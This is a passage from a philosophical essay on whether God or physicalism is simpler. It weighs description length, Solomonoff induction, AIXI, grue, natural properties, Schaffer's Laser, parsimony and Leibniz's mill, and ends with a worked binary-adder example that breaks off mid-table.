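Chaitin also worked out some actual overheads by writing the programs. In the version of LISP he built for *The Limits of Mathematics*, combining two programs so that they print their outputs together adds 56 bits. A routine that reads in raw data, with every bit doubled to mark where the data stops, takes up 140 bits. A translator between two ordinary programming languages would be longer, but still far shorter than a trillion bits.

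The trouble comes when the things under comparison are themselves short. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Language | Laws of physics | Unlimited mind | Which starts ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, an ordinary language | 5,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Physics, by a factor of 2^45,000 |
| V, which has Mind built in | 5,000 bits | 20 bits | Mind, by a factor of 2^4,980 |

Both rows are consistent with the invariance theorem if c is 50,000. It would have to be about that large, because U can run V's programs only if it is first given a full description of the mind built into V. In this dispute, the constant is therefore roughly the amount of information needed to specify a mind, which is what the two sides disagree about.

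Defenders of Solomonoff's approach often say that the choice of language stops mattering as evidence comes in. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the precise result behind this claim in a few lines. Forecasters receive a penalty of −log₂ p whenever something happens to which they had given probability p, so giving each side of a fair coin probability 1/2 leads to a penalty of one bit per toss. However long they go on predicting, a forecaster who mixes many hypotheses and gives the true one a weight of only 2^(−50,000) will do worse than someone who knew the truth all along by at most 50,000 bits in total, which is less information than a single photograph can contain.

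However, evidence narrows the gap only when the two hypotheses give it different probabilities. A theist and an atheist who accept the same physics expect the same eclipses, so a million more photographs of the Moon will not change either one's mind. Their expectations differ about fairly few things, such as life, suffering or miracles, and most of those are hard to put into numbers. Marcus Hutter, one of the leading developers of Solomonoff's theory, admits in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler (a program that translates between programming languages). In Neth's example, you would expect another zero after a row of zeros, but on some universal machines the shortest program that fits the row prints ones from then on. He also shows that eventual agreement is guaranteed only for ideal predictors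 that no computer can run. Computable approximations may never agree.

So a theist who insists on a language with Mind built in makes no mathematical mistake. The critic needs a reason other than description length to reject that language, because every description length already depends on the choice of language.

The critic can still reasonably reply that the languages that have worked well in physics do not contain minds. The rest of this comparison uses such a language because the file-size argument should be strongest there.

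### Short recipes

The size of a file that runs a mind is only an upper bound on the mind's description length, because a much shorter program may produce the same file. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute description length in general. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a page of online notes, credits an elegant proof to Nohre. One standard version starts by supposing that a program P can compute the description length of any string. You could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses P to check each one, and prints the first whose description length exceeds a billion bits. If P is a million bits long, the second program is only slightly longer. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

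Human beings are a good example of a short recipe. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and as there are four possible letters, each takes two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so even a bare list of where each connection leads would need about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times as much information as the genome contains. Only one or two per cent of the genome codes for proteins.

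The comparison isn't quite fair, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and much of the detail in an adult brain comes from experience or chance. But you can specify some human mind without specifying the exact wiring of any particular one.

Language models are a less clear case. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code, apart from the general-purpose library it uses. The code is tens of kilobytes long, and the trained weights are about 500 megabytes. But training also requires some 17 gigabytes of text, so the code and text together are larger than the weights. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, needed no such text because it started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network has more than 20 million parameters, yet anyone with the training code, the rules and the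 starting random numbers could in principle regenerate them. A short program can therefore contain everything needed for superhuman skill, at least at board games.

This weakens Alexander's argument considerably. He asks how long a working program would have to be, but he cites the sizes of finished files. A theist might also point out that description length does not depend on history. If a short program would eventually print out a vast mind, that mind has a short description, even if it has always existed and nothing ever ran the program.

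The theist lacks a recipe for God's mind. AlphaZero could learn without examples because the rules of chess determine who has won, and evolution worked through the survival and death of organisms across a whole planet. A recipe for God would have to produce a mind that knows and values the right things, with nothing outside it to learn from.

### Minds inside a universe

Physicalists believe in billions of minds, but they don't have to specify each one separately. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that starts from the laws of physics and simulates the whole universe, including every civilisation that arises. He puts the laws at "500 bits, or whatever", and everything else follows from running the program.

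The 500-bit figure is a guess and probably too low. Physicists currently need about 26 constants that no theory explains, and writing each to 20 or 30 bits of precision would take 520 to 780 bits, before any equations. Yudkowsky also counts every quantum branch of the universe as real. If only one branch is real, the program can give only the probabilities of what happens, which worsens the theory's fit to the data rather than lengthening the program. But even if the laws took 50,000 bits, they would be far shorter than a file for one human brain.

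Earth by itself has a longer description than the universe that contains it. To print only Earth, the program must also specify Earth's location, and Yudkowsky thinks this could take about as much information as listing the positions of Earth's atoms. For the same reason, a single mind by itself can be far more complex than a universe full of minds.

The Thor example therefore proves less than it first seems to. If you hear footsteps on your roof, the theory that your neighbour Bob is up there needn't specify Bob's brain from scratch. The laws of nature and the history of the Earth already account for people, and one more adds little information. In the myths Thor has parents, so someone could say the same of him. Hutter mentions a version of the measure that captures this, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program for x when the machine also receives background knowledge y. Given a complete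 description of one human brain, describing another takes relatively few extra bits. Thor's power over the weather is harder to account for in this way, since nothing in our background knowledge resembles it.

God can't use Bob's excuse, because the theist does not think that the laws of nature produced him. But he might help to explain the laws. The comparison is then between

K(God) + K(laws | God) and K(laws)

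where the middle term is whatever information you must add to get our laws once you have assumed God. If God would obviously choose these laws, the middle term is close to zero. In practice nobody can deduce the mass of the electron from God's goodness, so much of the information has to go in anyway. And there is a ceiling on how much the theist can save. If the laws take 5,000 bits, explaining them perfectly saves 5,000 bits, so on this evidence alone God would have to cost less than that, which is 625 bytes. Swinburne and Adelstein think that God easily meets this condition, while on Alexander's figures he would exceed the limit many millions of times over.

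### An ideal agent in one line

There is a definition of something like an unlimited intelligence that might fit into 625 bytes. Hutter proposed it around 2000 and called it AIXI. *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* presents it as a general agent built on Solomonoff's work. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner only predicts, while AIXI also acts. At each step k it takes an action a, receives an observation o and a numerical reward r, and plans ahead to some final step m. Its rule is

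aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−|q|)

The last sum is over programs q, each a possible complete description of the agent's surroundings. It includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, and it weights each by 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so shorter programs get more weight. The alternating sums and maximums to the left cover possible futures. For each observation and reward that could follow an action, the formula assumes that the agent will again choose the best action available, and so on until the last step. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

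Nobody can run this, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a given length and running time, and that version can be written as a fairly short program. By a certain standard, it would do at least as well as any agent within the same limits. But if the length limit were 1,000 bits, it would have to go through more than 10^300 programs at every step, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

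Description length doesn't count running time, so by Alexander's own measure an extremely capable agent may have a short description. Much of a large weights file probably consists of stored facts and shortcuts that let a network answer in seconds. A being with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the shortcuts. This seems to be the best reply to the claim that greater capability must take more bits to specify, and it doesn't require dualism.

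AIXI still falls far short of God. It begins knowing nothing about its surroundings and has to learn from observation, whereas God is supposed to know how things are before there is anything to observe. The formula also doesn't specify what is worth wanting. The reward comes from outside, and AIXI would destroy planets very effectively if that were rewarded. To make it good, somebody would have to add a definition of goodness to the formula. If Parfit was right that a fully rational being responds to objective reasons, this might take no extra bits, but AIXI is about as rational as an agent can be in the technical sense and would respond only to the reward. AIXI's definition also assumes a reference machine that fixes the weights, which again raises the problem of choosing a language.

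### Everything at once

A collection can have a shorter description than its individual members. A tiny program can print every string of a million bits, but a typical string on that list needs a program of about a million bits. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist’s View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, observed that computing all computable universes may likewise take much less information than computing just ours. The usual method is to run the first possible program for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on. This way, no program delays the others indefinitely, and each gets as many steps as it needs.

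The list of all strings has a short description because it leaves nothing out, so it doesn't support Adelstein's suggestion that a being who knows everything might be simpler than one who knows only some things. A program that prints every possible English sentence will print every truth expressible in English, but it will also print the denial of each one, and nobody would say that it knows anything. To know which sentences are true, a mind has to exclude the others, and the short description doesn't include the information needed to do so.

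Some large collections of truths take little information to specify because they all follow from something short. A very short program can print every correct sum, because all sums follow from one rule. Similarly, if every fact about our universe followed from 5,000 bits of law, a mind that already contained those laws and had unlimited time to work out what they imply would need few extra bits to know every fact.

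Atheists can use the same trick. The hypothesis "every computable universe exists" is short and contains no God, or at least no uncomputable one. Poston's many-worlds atheist holds a similar view.

### What no program can compute

Some facts can't all be derived from a short set of rules. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If there were such a program, H, you could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D stops, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Yet each program either stops or doesn't, and an omniscient being would know which.

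Chaitin packed these facts into one number. His halting probability is

Ω_U = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts on U

Ω is the chance that a universal computer U will eventually stop when given a program made of coin tosses. If you knew the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω, you could run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p of length |p| bits stopped, until the total matched those digits. Any program of up to 1,000 bits that was still running would then have to run forever, because stopping would push the total too high. The digits therefore determine which of those programs ever stop. No program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print them, and the same holds for any other number of digits. So no finite program can print all of Ω, even though its definition takes one line.

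Omniscience works in the same way. "It knows every truth" is a short definition, and no program satisfies it.

Alexander says that the penalty for an unlimited mind should be the size of the weights file for a superintelligent AI that had infinite capabilities and knew everything. No such file could exist, so on his measure an omniscient God has no finite description length and gets a starting probability of zero, as does anything else that no program can compute. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue called this a blind spot. Solomonoff's rule would give a probability of zero to a box that always answered halting questions correctly, even if one were sitting on the table and had never been wrong.

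A probability of zero is suspicious here, because no evidence could raise it. The hypothesis gets zero because the method considers only what programs can produce, not because anyone has weighed it and found it too long. Sterkenburg regards this restriction to computable patterns as a substantive assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

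Critics also can't dismiss a definition just because it lacks a program, since Solomonoff's own ideal reasoner lacks one too. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. So a reasoner that eventually learns every computable pattern cannot be computable. Anyone who thinks this reasoner makes sense as an ideal should allow that an omniscient mind might make sense too.

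This helps the theist less than one might expect. If programs are the wrong measure, the obvious alternative is the length of a definition, but that also depends on the language. Plain English is unsuitable because it allows contradictory definitions. "The smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words" is itself a definition of under twenty words, so the number it picks out can't exist. Formal languages avoid this by restricting what they can express. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for arithmetic, so even "knows every truth of arithmetic" needs a richer language, and the truths of that language need a richer one again. Adding a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers all of Turing's questions, has a similar result, because the oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs but not for programs that use the oracle.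 To give omniscience a short definition, a theist has to choose a language with some notion of truth or knowledge already built in, much as "import Mind" relies on a library that already contains a mind.

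## What decides which ideas a theory may take as basic?

Almost any theory written in words looks short if it can use its key idea without defining it. The choice of reference machine causes the same problem for programs.

### Green and grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". His definition uses a cutoff date, say the start of 2030. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

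Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2031. Everyone expects that emerald to be green, and neither the evidence nor the length of the sentences explains why.

The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is less basic than "green", because "green" also needs a date if we start from different words. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would say that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2030, or if it is bleen and not examined by then. She could define "blue" in the same way, so each pair of words can be defined using the other.

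David Lewis showed in 1983 that the trick works for any theory, whatever its length or content. Let F be the property that a thing has if and only if it exists in a world where the theory is true. The theory then becomes "everything is F".

Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a perfectly natural property, such as charge or mass, are exactly alike in some respect, and the property helps determine what they can do. There are few such properties, and together they are enough to describe everything else. To compare two theories fairly, we should write both in a language whose undefined words name only perfectly natural properties. F would then need a definition as long as the original theory.

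Theodore Sider extended this idea from properties to every undefined term in a theory, including logical words such as "all". In his view, someone who leaves an idea undefined makes a claim about the structure of the world that could be wrong. People who took "grue" as basic would be mistaken about that structure even if everything they wrote about emeralds were true.

### Could "mind" be a natural property?

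Lewis was a physicalist and expected physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties. But his definition doesn't require them to be physical, so a dualist can use it too. Alexander guesses that Adelstein is a realist about minds and a nominalist about aircraft. On this reading, "aircraft" is only a convenient label for certain things people build, while "mind" names something that exists regardless of our labels.

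Alexander thinks that "mind" is a label too. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the words "Taj Mahal" are a short way to refer to one particular building. We might then describe a lesser building as like the Taj Mahal but smaller and with fewer minarets. This description is longer than "Taj Mahal" only because we already had a name for the grander building. A full description of the Taj Mahal would still have to cover every brick and window.

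Lewis's test of exact resemblance also seems to count against "mind". Any two electrons have exactly the same charge, but it is hard to say how an octopus's mind and a human's are exactly alike. This makes "mind" look more like "vehicle" than like "charge". Particular experiences seem to fit the test better, since two people's headaches could presumably feel exactly the same. A theist might reply that all minds share something simpler, a subject who is aware. That could be a natural property, but it doesn't include knowing anything or being able to do anything, and Adelstein needs both.

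But the test can't settle the matter by itself. If there is a God whose knowledge isn't made up of anything else, then knowing may well be a natural property, however varied human knowledge is. So theists and atheists can disagree about the right language for the same reasons they disagree about God.

### Properties we can observe

Swinburne instead prefers basic properties that are "more readily observable". He counts a property as one if we learn it from examples, as we learn "green", and as two or more if we define it by joining others with "and" or "or". This deals with "grue" quite well, because you can see that an emerald is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue you also need to know the date.

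Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, argues that this rule cannot serve Swinburne's purpose. Swinburne wants simplicity to fix how probable a theory is before any evidence, but the rule makes simplicity depend on how easily we can observe things, and that depends on our senses and on whether anyone has built a telescope or an MRI scanner. Swinburne has replied that the observability of some properties depends logically on that of others. Langtry thinks this reply would work only if certain laws of nature, such as those about the wavelengths we can see, were necessary truths.

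Properties are also hard to count. Being a bachelor could be two properties, being unmarried and being a man, or four, if "man" divides into adult, male and human. A property can also be easy to recognise without being simple. Many two-year-olds can reliably identify women and none can identify protons, but being a woman seems far more complex than being a proton. So our familiarity with minds is weak evidence that being a mind is simple.

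Langtry's most serious objection concerns what it means for a theory to assume a property. Suppose a theory assumes every property mentioned in anything that follows from it. Theism implies that an omnipotent God could prevent there being any tennis players or unicorns, so it would assume the properties of being a tennis player and being a unicorn, along with an enormous number of others. Swinburne told Langtry that he rejects this principle. But without it, "this tablet contains aspirin" apparently doesn't assume the property of containing an acid, although aspirin is an acid. The simplicity of a claim then depends on which of its consequences someone happened to state.

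Swinburne could avoid the long list of attributes if all of them are really one property, which he has called "pure, limitless, intentional power". Langtry replies that if this property is equivalent to being omnipotent, all-knowing, perfectly free and so on, we could conclude either that the list is simpler than it looks or that the property is more complex than it looks. Langtry takes no position on whether theism is simple, and his objections don't settle the question.

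### Things, kinds and ideas

Even with an agreed set of basic properties, you can measure how much a theory assumes by counting the things it takes to exist, the kinds of thing, or the ideas it leaves undefined. Philosophers call the things and kinds a theory's ontology and the undefined ideas its ideology, a word that has no political meaning here.

Lewis thought only the number of kinds matters. This suited him, because he believed that every possible world is as real as ours, which adds infinitely many things but, he argued, no new kind. Nolan (1997) defends counting the things as well. One of his examples comes from the history of chemistry. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen to make two litres of steam. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, as Amedeo Avogadro proposed, each oxygen molecule must supply oxygen for two molecules of steam. It could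 contain two atoms, or four, or six. Chemists settled on two, though every option involved the same kinds of atom.

Whether simplicity is measured by counting kinds or individual things also matters in theology. Twelve gods are twelve things of one kind, so if only kinds matter, monotheism is no simpler than belief in the gods of Olympus. Swinburne's preference for a single God depends on counting individual things as well as kinds.

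We can likewise count either individual ideas or kinds of idea. Cowling (2013) argues that we should count kinds of undefined idea. He uses this against Sider's defence of the view that nothing has parts, so that there are particles but strictly speaking no tables. That view is attractive partly because it doesn't need the idea of a part. If Cowling is right, dropping one idea gains little when others of the same kind remain. A theist could use his approach to argue that knowing, wanting and intending are all ideas of one kind, so a theory that already includes one of them adds little complexity by including the others. But a physicalist who can define all three in physical terms needs no undefined ideas of that kind.

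### Counting only what is fundamental

Ockham's razor is the principle that we should not multiply entities without necessity. In 2015 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed replacing it with a principle he calls the Laser, that we should not multiply *fundamental* entities without necessity. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra describe his main example in *The Razor and the Laser*. A physicist called Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that all of them are combinations of 10 types of string. Feng believes in 110 types of thing and Esther in only 100, but physicists would surely see Feng's theory as an improvement. Schaffer concludes that the particles don't count against Feng's theory, because they are made of strings the theory already includes.

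This is roughly how his rule would apply to theories of mind:

| View | Fundamental | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Basic physical things | Brains, thoughts and headaches |
| Property dualism | Basic physical things and properties of experience | Brains, and whatever thinking they do |
| Substance dualism | Basic physical things and every soul | Bodies and brains |
| Theism with physical human minds | Basic physical things and God | Brains and human minds |
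| Berkeley's idealism | Minds, including God's | Tables and planets |

A physicalist can therefore believe in eight billion human minds without adding anything to the list of basic things. A substance dualist has to add eight billion souls to that list if we count individuals, or one more kind of thing if we count only kinds.

How many fundamental things a theist must accept depends on what "fundamental" means. Feng's strings make up Esther's particles, but electrons are not made of God. He is supposed to have caused them to exist, and a thing with a cause can still be fundamental in Schaffer's sense if it doesn't consist of anything else. On this reading, the theist must accept every fundamental thing the physicalist accepts, plus God. Only an idealist like Berkeley can leave matter out.

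However, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra suggest that fundamental things count against a theory because the theory leaves them unexplained. If that is the reason, electrons don't count against theism, since God explains them. Swinburne, in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument from Fine-Tuning*, appears to count this way when he says that theism postulates only one entity and that naturalism needs many more. But a physicalist can also get down to one. Schaffer himself has argued that the whole universe is more fundamental than its parts, which would make it the only fundamental thing. The two theories would then be tied, and the count ignores how much each entity contains, so an all-knowing God counts the same as a God who knows only one fact.

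Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra also deny that adding non-fundamental things never makes a theory worse. Feng's theory may be better simply because it explains the particles that Esther had to take for granted. Baron and Jonathan Tallant (2018) likewise suggest that Feng's theory may be better because it is deeper or more unified, and they defend the old razor. Suppose a third physicist, Dave, adds 200 more types of particle to Feng's theory, all made of the same strings, although no observation requires them. These additions don't violate the Laser, but they make the theory worse. Human minds differ from Dave's particles because we already know that people think, so a physicalist can include minds under either rule.

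Schaffer also says that telekinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone, would require a new fundamental force, and he counts this against it. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reply that the problem is a conflict with our best physics, not the number of forces. The same distinction matters for souls. If a soul moves the body by pushing on nerve cells, physiologists could look for the push, so nobody would need to rely on parsimony.

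### Smart's loose laws

Parsimony matters most when two theories predict the same observations. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accepted that no experiment would distinguish the view that sensations such as pain are brain processes from the view that they are something extra that always accompanies brain processes. He thought we should choose the first view because it is simpler.

A dualist of the second sort needs laws linking brains to experiences, and Smart thought these would be unlike any other basic laws. The basic laws of physics concern simple things such as particles, and the behaviour of complicated things follows from them. A law linking the smell of coffee to a brain state would have to describe an arrangement of perhaps billions of cells, and it would explain nothing except the smell. Smart borrowed Herbert Feigl's term "nomological danglers" for sensations connected to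 the rest of science only by such laws. If a pain simply is a brain process, as lightning is an electrical discharge, no linking law is needed.

Pollack (2008) quotes a reply from William Lycan, a materialist who thinks dualism deserves a fairer hearing. Lycan says that the correlations Smart relied on, between each type of experience and a single type of brain state, "have never materialized". Pollack thinks Lycan concedes too much. But without those correlations, a physicalist can't simply equate each type of experience with one type of brain state, and a dualist can't write down the laws linking the two.

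Chalmers can reply with his comparison to electromagnetism. In the early 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell was still modelling electric and magnetic fields as the motion of tiny vortices in a medium. Nobody thinks physicists should have kept to mechanical models for the sake of simplicity, because mechanical ingredients couldn't explain electromagnetism. Chalmers argues that physical ingredients can't explain experience either. If he is right, a theory that doesn't take experience as basic is simpler only because it leaves experience unexplained.

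The comparison shows that a new primitive can be legitimate, but electromagnetism also helped explain light. Maxwell calculated from electrical and magnetic measurements that waves in the field should travel at about 310,000 kilometres per second. This was close to the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light was such a wave. Chalmers's laws would not predict any new physical event, since he leaves physics as it is. He can answer that we observe experience itself, and that a theory should account for it even if doing so yields no new physical predictions.

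Smart's complaint about billions of cells is harder to answer by analogy. Every electron has the same charge, which is a single number. People can distinguish perhaps a million colours or more, and a separate law for each would make a very long theory. Chalmers hopes for a short set of basic laws and has speculated that they might connect experience to information. If he is right, Smart's objection is much weaker, but nobody has yet found such laws.

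To use this defence for God's knowledge, a theist would have to show that a physical account also leaves out something about knowing or planning.

### Does parsimony decide anything in philosophy?

Huemer (2009) notes in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* that Smart later had second thoughts about his appeal to simplicity. Huemer goes further and doubts that parsimony is evidence of truth in typical philosophical disputes. He considers four explanations of why parsimony works in science and finds that none extends naturally to the argument for physicalism.

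One argument for favouring simple theories is that scientists prefer them and have been very successful, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. This may be circular if we need simplicity to show that scientists have found the truth. A second argument resembles Yudkowsky's about long programs and, like his, doesn't settle how two fairly short theories compare. A third is that there are more complex theories than simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. If there are two simple theories and 80 complex ones, you can think there is an 80 per cent chance that the truth is complex and still give each simple theory a probability of 10 per cent and each complex one only 1 per cent.

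Huemer thinks the fourth explanation is the most promising. A simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations, so it gains more when one of them occurs. When Urbain Le Verrier proposed a new planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he could adjust its mass and its orbit. With 83 new planets he would have had 166 things to adjust, and could have explained almost any irregularity. Suppose a simple theory S allows two equally likely results and a complex theory C allows those two and two more. If E is one of the results that both allow, then

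P(E|S) / P(E|C) = (1/2) / (1/4) = 2

So E doubles the odds in favour of S. But this advantage disappears if both theories fit the same range of results. Whichever brain state turns out to accompany pain, a physicalist can say that pain is that state and a dualist can say that a law connects the two, so neither theory makes a riskier prediction than the other.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, reached a related conclusion over several decades. Velasco, reviewing Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, explains that Sober first thought simplicity was a virtue everywhere and for the same reason, but later decided it has no evidential value of its own. For example, biologists often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. This makes sense if changes are rare, but if they are common, that tree may not be the most probable. The preference is therefore justified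 by background knowledge about how common changes are. We have no similar knowledge of how often universes contain extra laws about experience.

McIntyre gives another reason why the scientific case for simplicity may not apply to philosophy. A complicated curve can pass through every measurement by fitting the random errors as well as the pattern, which makes it worse at predicting the next measurement. He argues that philosophers' data don't contain random errors like these.

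A theory that includes all the claims of another and adds more is less probable, since more of its claims could be false. This reasoning doesn't apply to dualism and physicalism, because neither includes all the other's claims. Physicalists hold that physics is correct and also that nothing exists beyond the physical and what it fixes, and dualists deny the second claim.

These doubts weaken the critics' case, but they weaken Swinburne and Adelstein's more. A physicalist can give up the argument from parsimony and still point to evidence about brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the razor can also be a rule about which theory to adopt for scientific work rather than which to believe, and physicalists could keep it in that form. Swinburne and Adelstein use simplicity to argue that God has a decent probability before any evidence, so they need it to be a guide to truth,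 even on a question as large as whether God exists.

### One per cent of one per cent

Adelstein's fallback figure, 1 per cent of 1 per cent, allows for uncertainty about how to measure simplicity. To defend it, he compares a theory of physics that may be incoherent but would be extremely simple if it worked with one that is coherent but very complicated. He prefers the first, because a small chance of great simplicity can outweigh the certainty that the other theory is complicated.

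The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a critic is 99 per cent sure of a measure that gives God a probability of 2^(−50,000), and gives the other 1 per cent to a measure that Adelstein likes, on which God has a probability of 1 per cent. Then

P(God) = 0.99 × 2^(−50,000) + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The critic's preferred measure contributes almost nothing to the total. If she lowered her confidence in Adelstein's measure to one in a million, the total would fall to 1 in 100 million, still vastly larger than 2^(−50,000). So anyone even slightly unsure how to measure simplicity should not use a file size to justify near-certainty that there is no God.

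Alexander's example of gremlins that explain quantum gravity and are perfectly simple by stipulation shows that the same method can support far too much. He calls the argument an epistemic version of Pascal's Wager, though he admits that he has no good solution to any form of the wager. He suspects that Adelstein hasn't penalised claims of perfect simplicity enough. Some such penalty seems necessary, because rival theories have to share a limited amount of probability. It would be easy to invent more than 10,000 rival gremlin theories by varying the gremlins' number or habits, and most of these theories must get far less than 1 in 10,000, even if the gremlins in each are stipulated to be perfectly simple.

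Adelstein also has to let his opponents use the same argument. There may be at least a 1 per cent chance that some account, perhaps one on which every possible world exists, makes a godless universe simple. If such an account works, that universe may have a probability of at least 1 per cent. Atheism then also gets a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, equal to theism's.

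## How can parts that do not think add up to something that does?

Schaffer's rule lets a physicalist accept thoughts without counting them as extra basic ingredients, but only if thoughts consist of physical things in some arrangement. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, was sure they don't. In 1714 he asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, and to suppose it was enlarged until they could walk into it as into a windmill. Inside they would find "only parts pushing one another", and nothing to explain a perception.

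### Leibniz's mill

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* interprets this as an argument about unity. When you look at a street, the houses and the people all appear to a single "I". Leibniz thought only something truly one could be that "I", and matter is never truly one because it can always be divided further. So he looked for perception in simple substances, which have no parts.

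Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two different arguments in Leibniz's earlier uses of the mill. In a letter of 1702, Leibniz compares traces in the brain to images in a mirror. Both may represent things accurately, but a mirror perceives nothing. Leibniz defined perception as the representation of many things in something simple, so by his definition a brain, which has parts, can't perceive. Duncan remarks that a materialist was very unlikely to accept this definition. In the *New Essays*, from about the same time, Leibniz argues that nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce thought, so they don't do so naturally. The best reply to this argument would be to show how they could produce it.

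Leibniz accepted that machines could do arithmetic. He built a calculating machine that could multiply, and in 1679 he sketched another that would add binary numbers by rolling marbles through gates. But his argument applies to cognition as well as to consciousness, because "perception" in his sense covers much of what we would call thought.

A full answer has to describe parts that do not think and show how their ordinary behaviour, given how they are connected, amounts to remembering or inferring. It also has to explain how the parts could have come together without a mind to arrange them, since otherwise every mind would need an earlier one. Whether experience can be built from such parts is a separate question.

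### Smaller and stupider parts

If we explain vision by putting a little man, or homunculus, in the brain to watch pictures that the eyes send him, we still have to explain how he sees. In remarks that Brockman published as *Intuition Pumps* (1996), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett says that the old comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard has this fault, since it leaves a clever operator at the control panel. He thinks the computer is the only idea anyone has had that gets rid of the operator.

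Dennett's method is to replace the little man with a team. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett quotes his 1978 description of it. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among parts that evaluate, remember and compare. The programmer then divides each of those jobs among less clever parts, and continues until the parts need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers. At that point a machine can replace them. The materialist William Lycan also defends the method. In a passage quoted in Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, he requires the members of each team to be more specialised and less talented than the whole they explain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, based a theory on this idea. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposes that a mind consists of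 many small "agents", each of which does something that takes no thought.

Oliver Selfridge's program Pandemonium, from the 1950s, shows how parts that do not think might together recognise a letter. Its lowest "demons" each look for one feature, such as a slanted line or a crossbar. Each letter has a demon that adds up the evidence for it, so two slanted lines and a crossbar count in favour of A. A last demon picks the letter with the highest total. None of the demons has to know what a letter is, because finding a line only requires checking whether a row of spots is dark, and finding the highest total only requires comparing two numbers over and over.

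Some people dislike the idea that the mind may work this way. Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism* reproduces Dennett's account of a 1978 debate. In Dennett's telling, the linguist Noam Chomsky conceded that thinking might turn out to be the work of a huge collection of improvised gadgets, but said that psychology would then not be interesting. Minsky replied that psychology could turn out to be like engineering. If Minsky was right, minds are unlikely to be simple in the way electric charge is, because a few short laws would not describe all the gadgets.

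### Adding with switches

Addition is a good test of the method because you can follow it all the way down. Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and their columns stand for ones, twos, fours, eights and so on. So 111 is 7, and 11 is 3. When you add two digits, A and B, there are only four cases:

| A | B | Carry | Digit to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
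| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When two binary digits, A and B, are added, the carry is 1 only if both are 1, and the digit to write is 1 only if exactly one of them is. A circuit that adds them therefore needs one part that computes AND, for the carry, and another that computes XOR, for the digit to write.

You can build both from transistors, which act as switches that a voltage opens or closes. If you put two switches one after the other on a wire, current gets through only when both are closed, which gives AND. If you put them side by side, current gets through when either is closed, which gives OR. NOT is a circuit whose output is high when its input is low, and low when its input is high. XOR follows from these:

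A XOR B = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Every column after the first may also receive a carry, C, from the column to its right. The circuit for such a column is a full adder, and it works out

digit = (A XOR B) XOR C
carry out = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

To add 7 and 3, the circuits work through 111 and 011 from right to left:

| Column | A | B | Carry in | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
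| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

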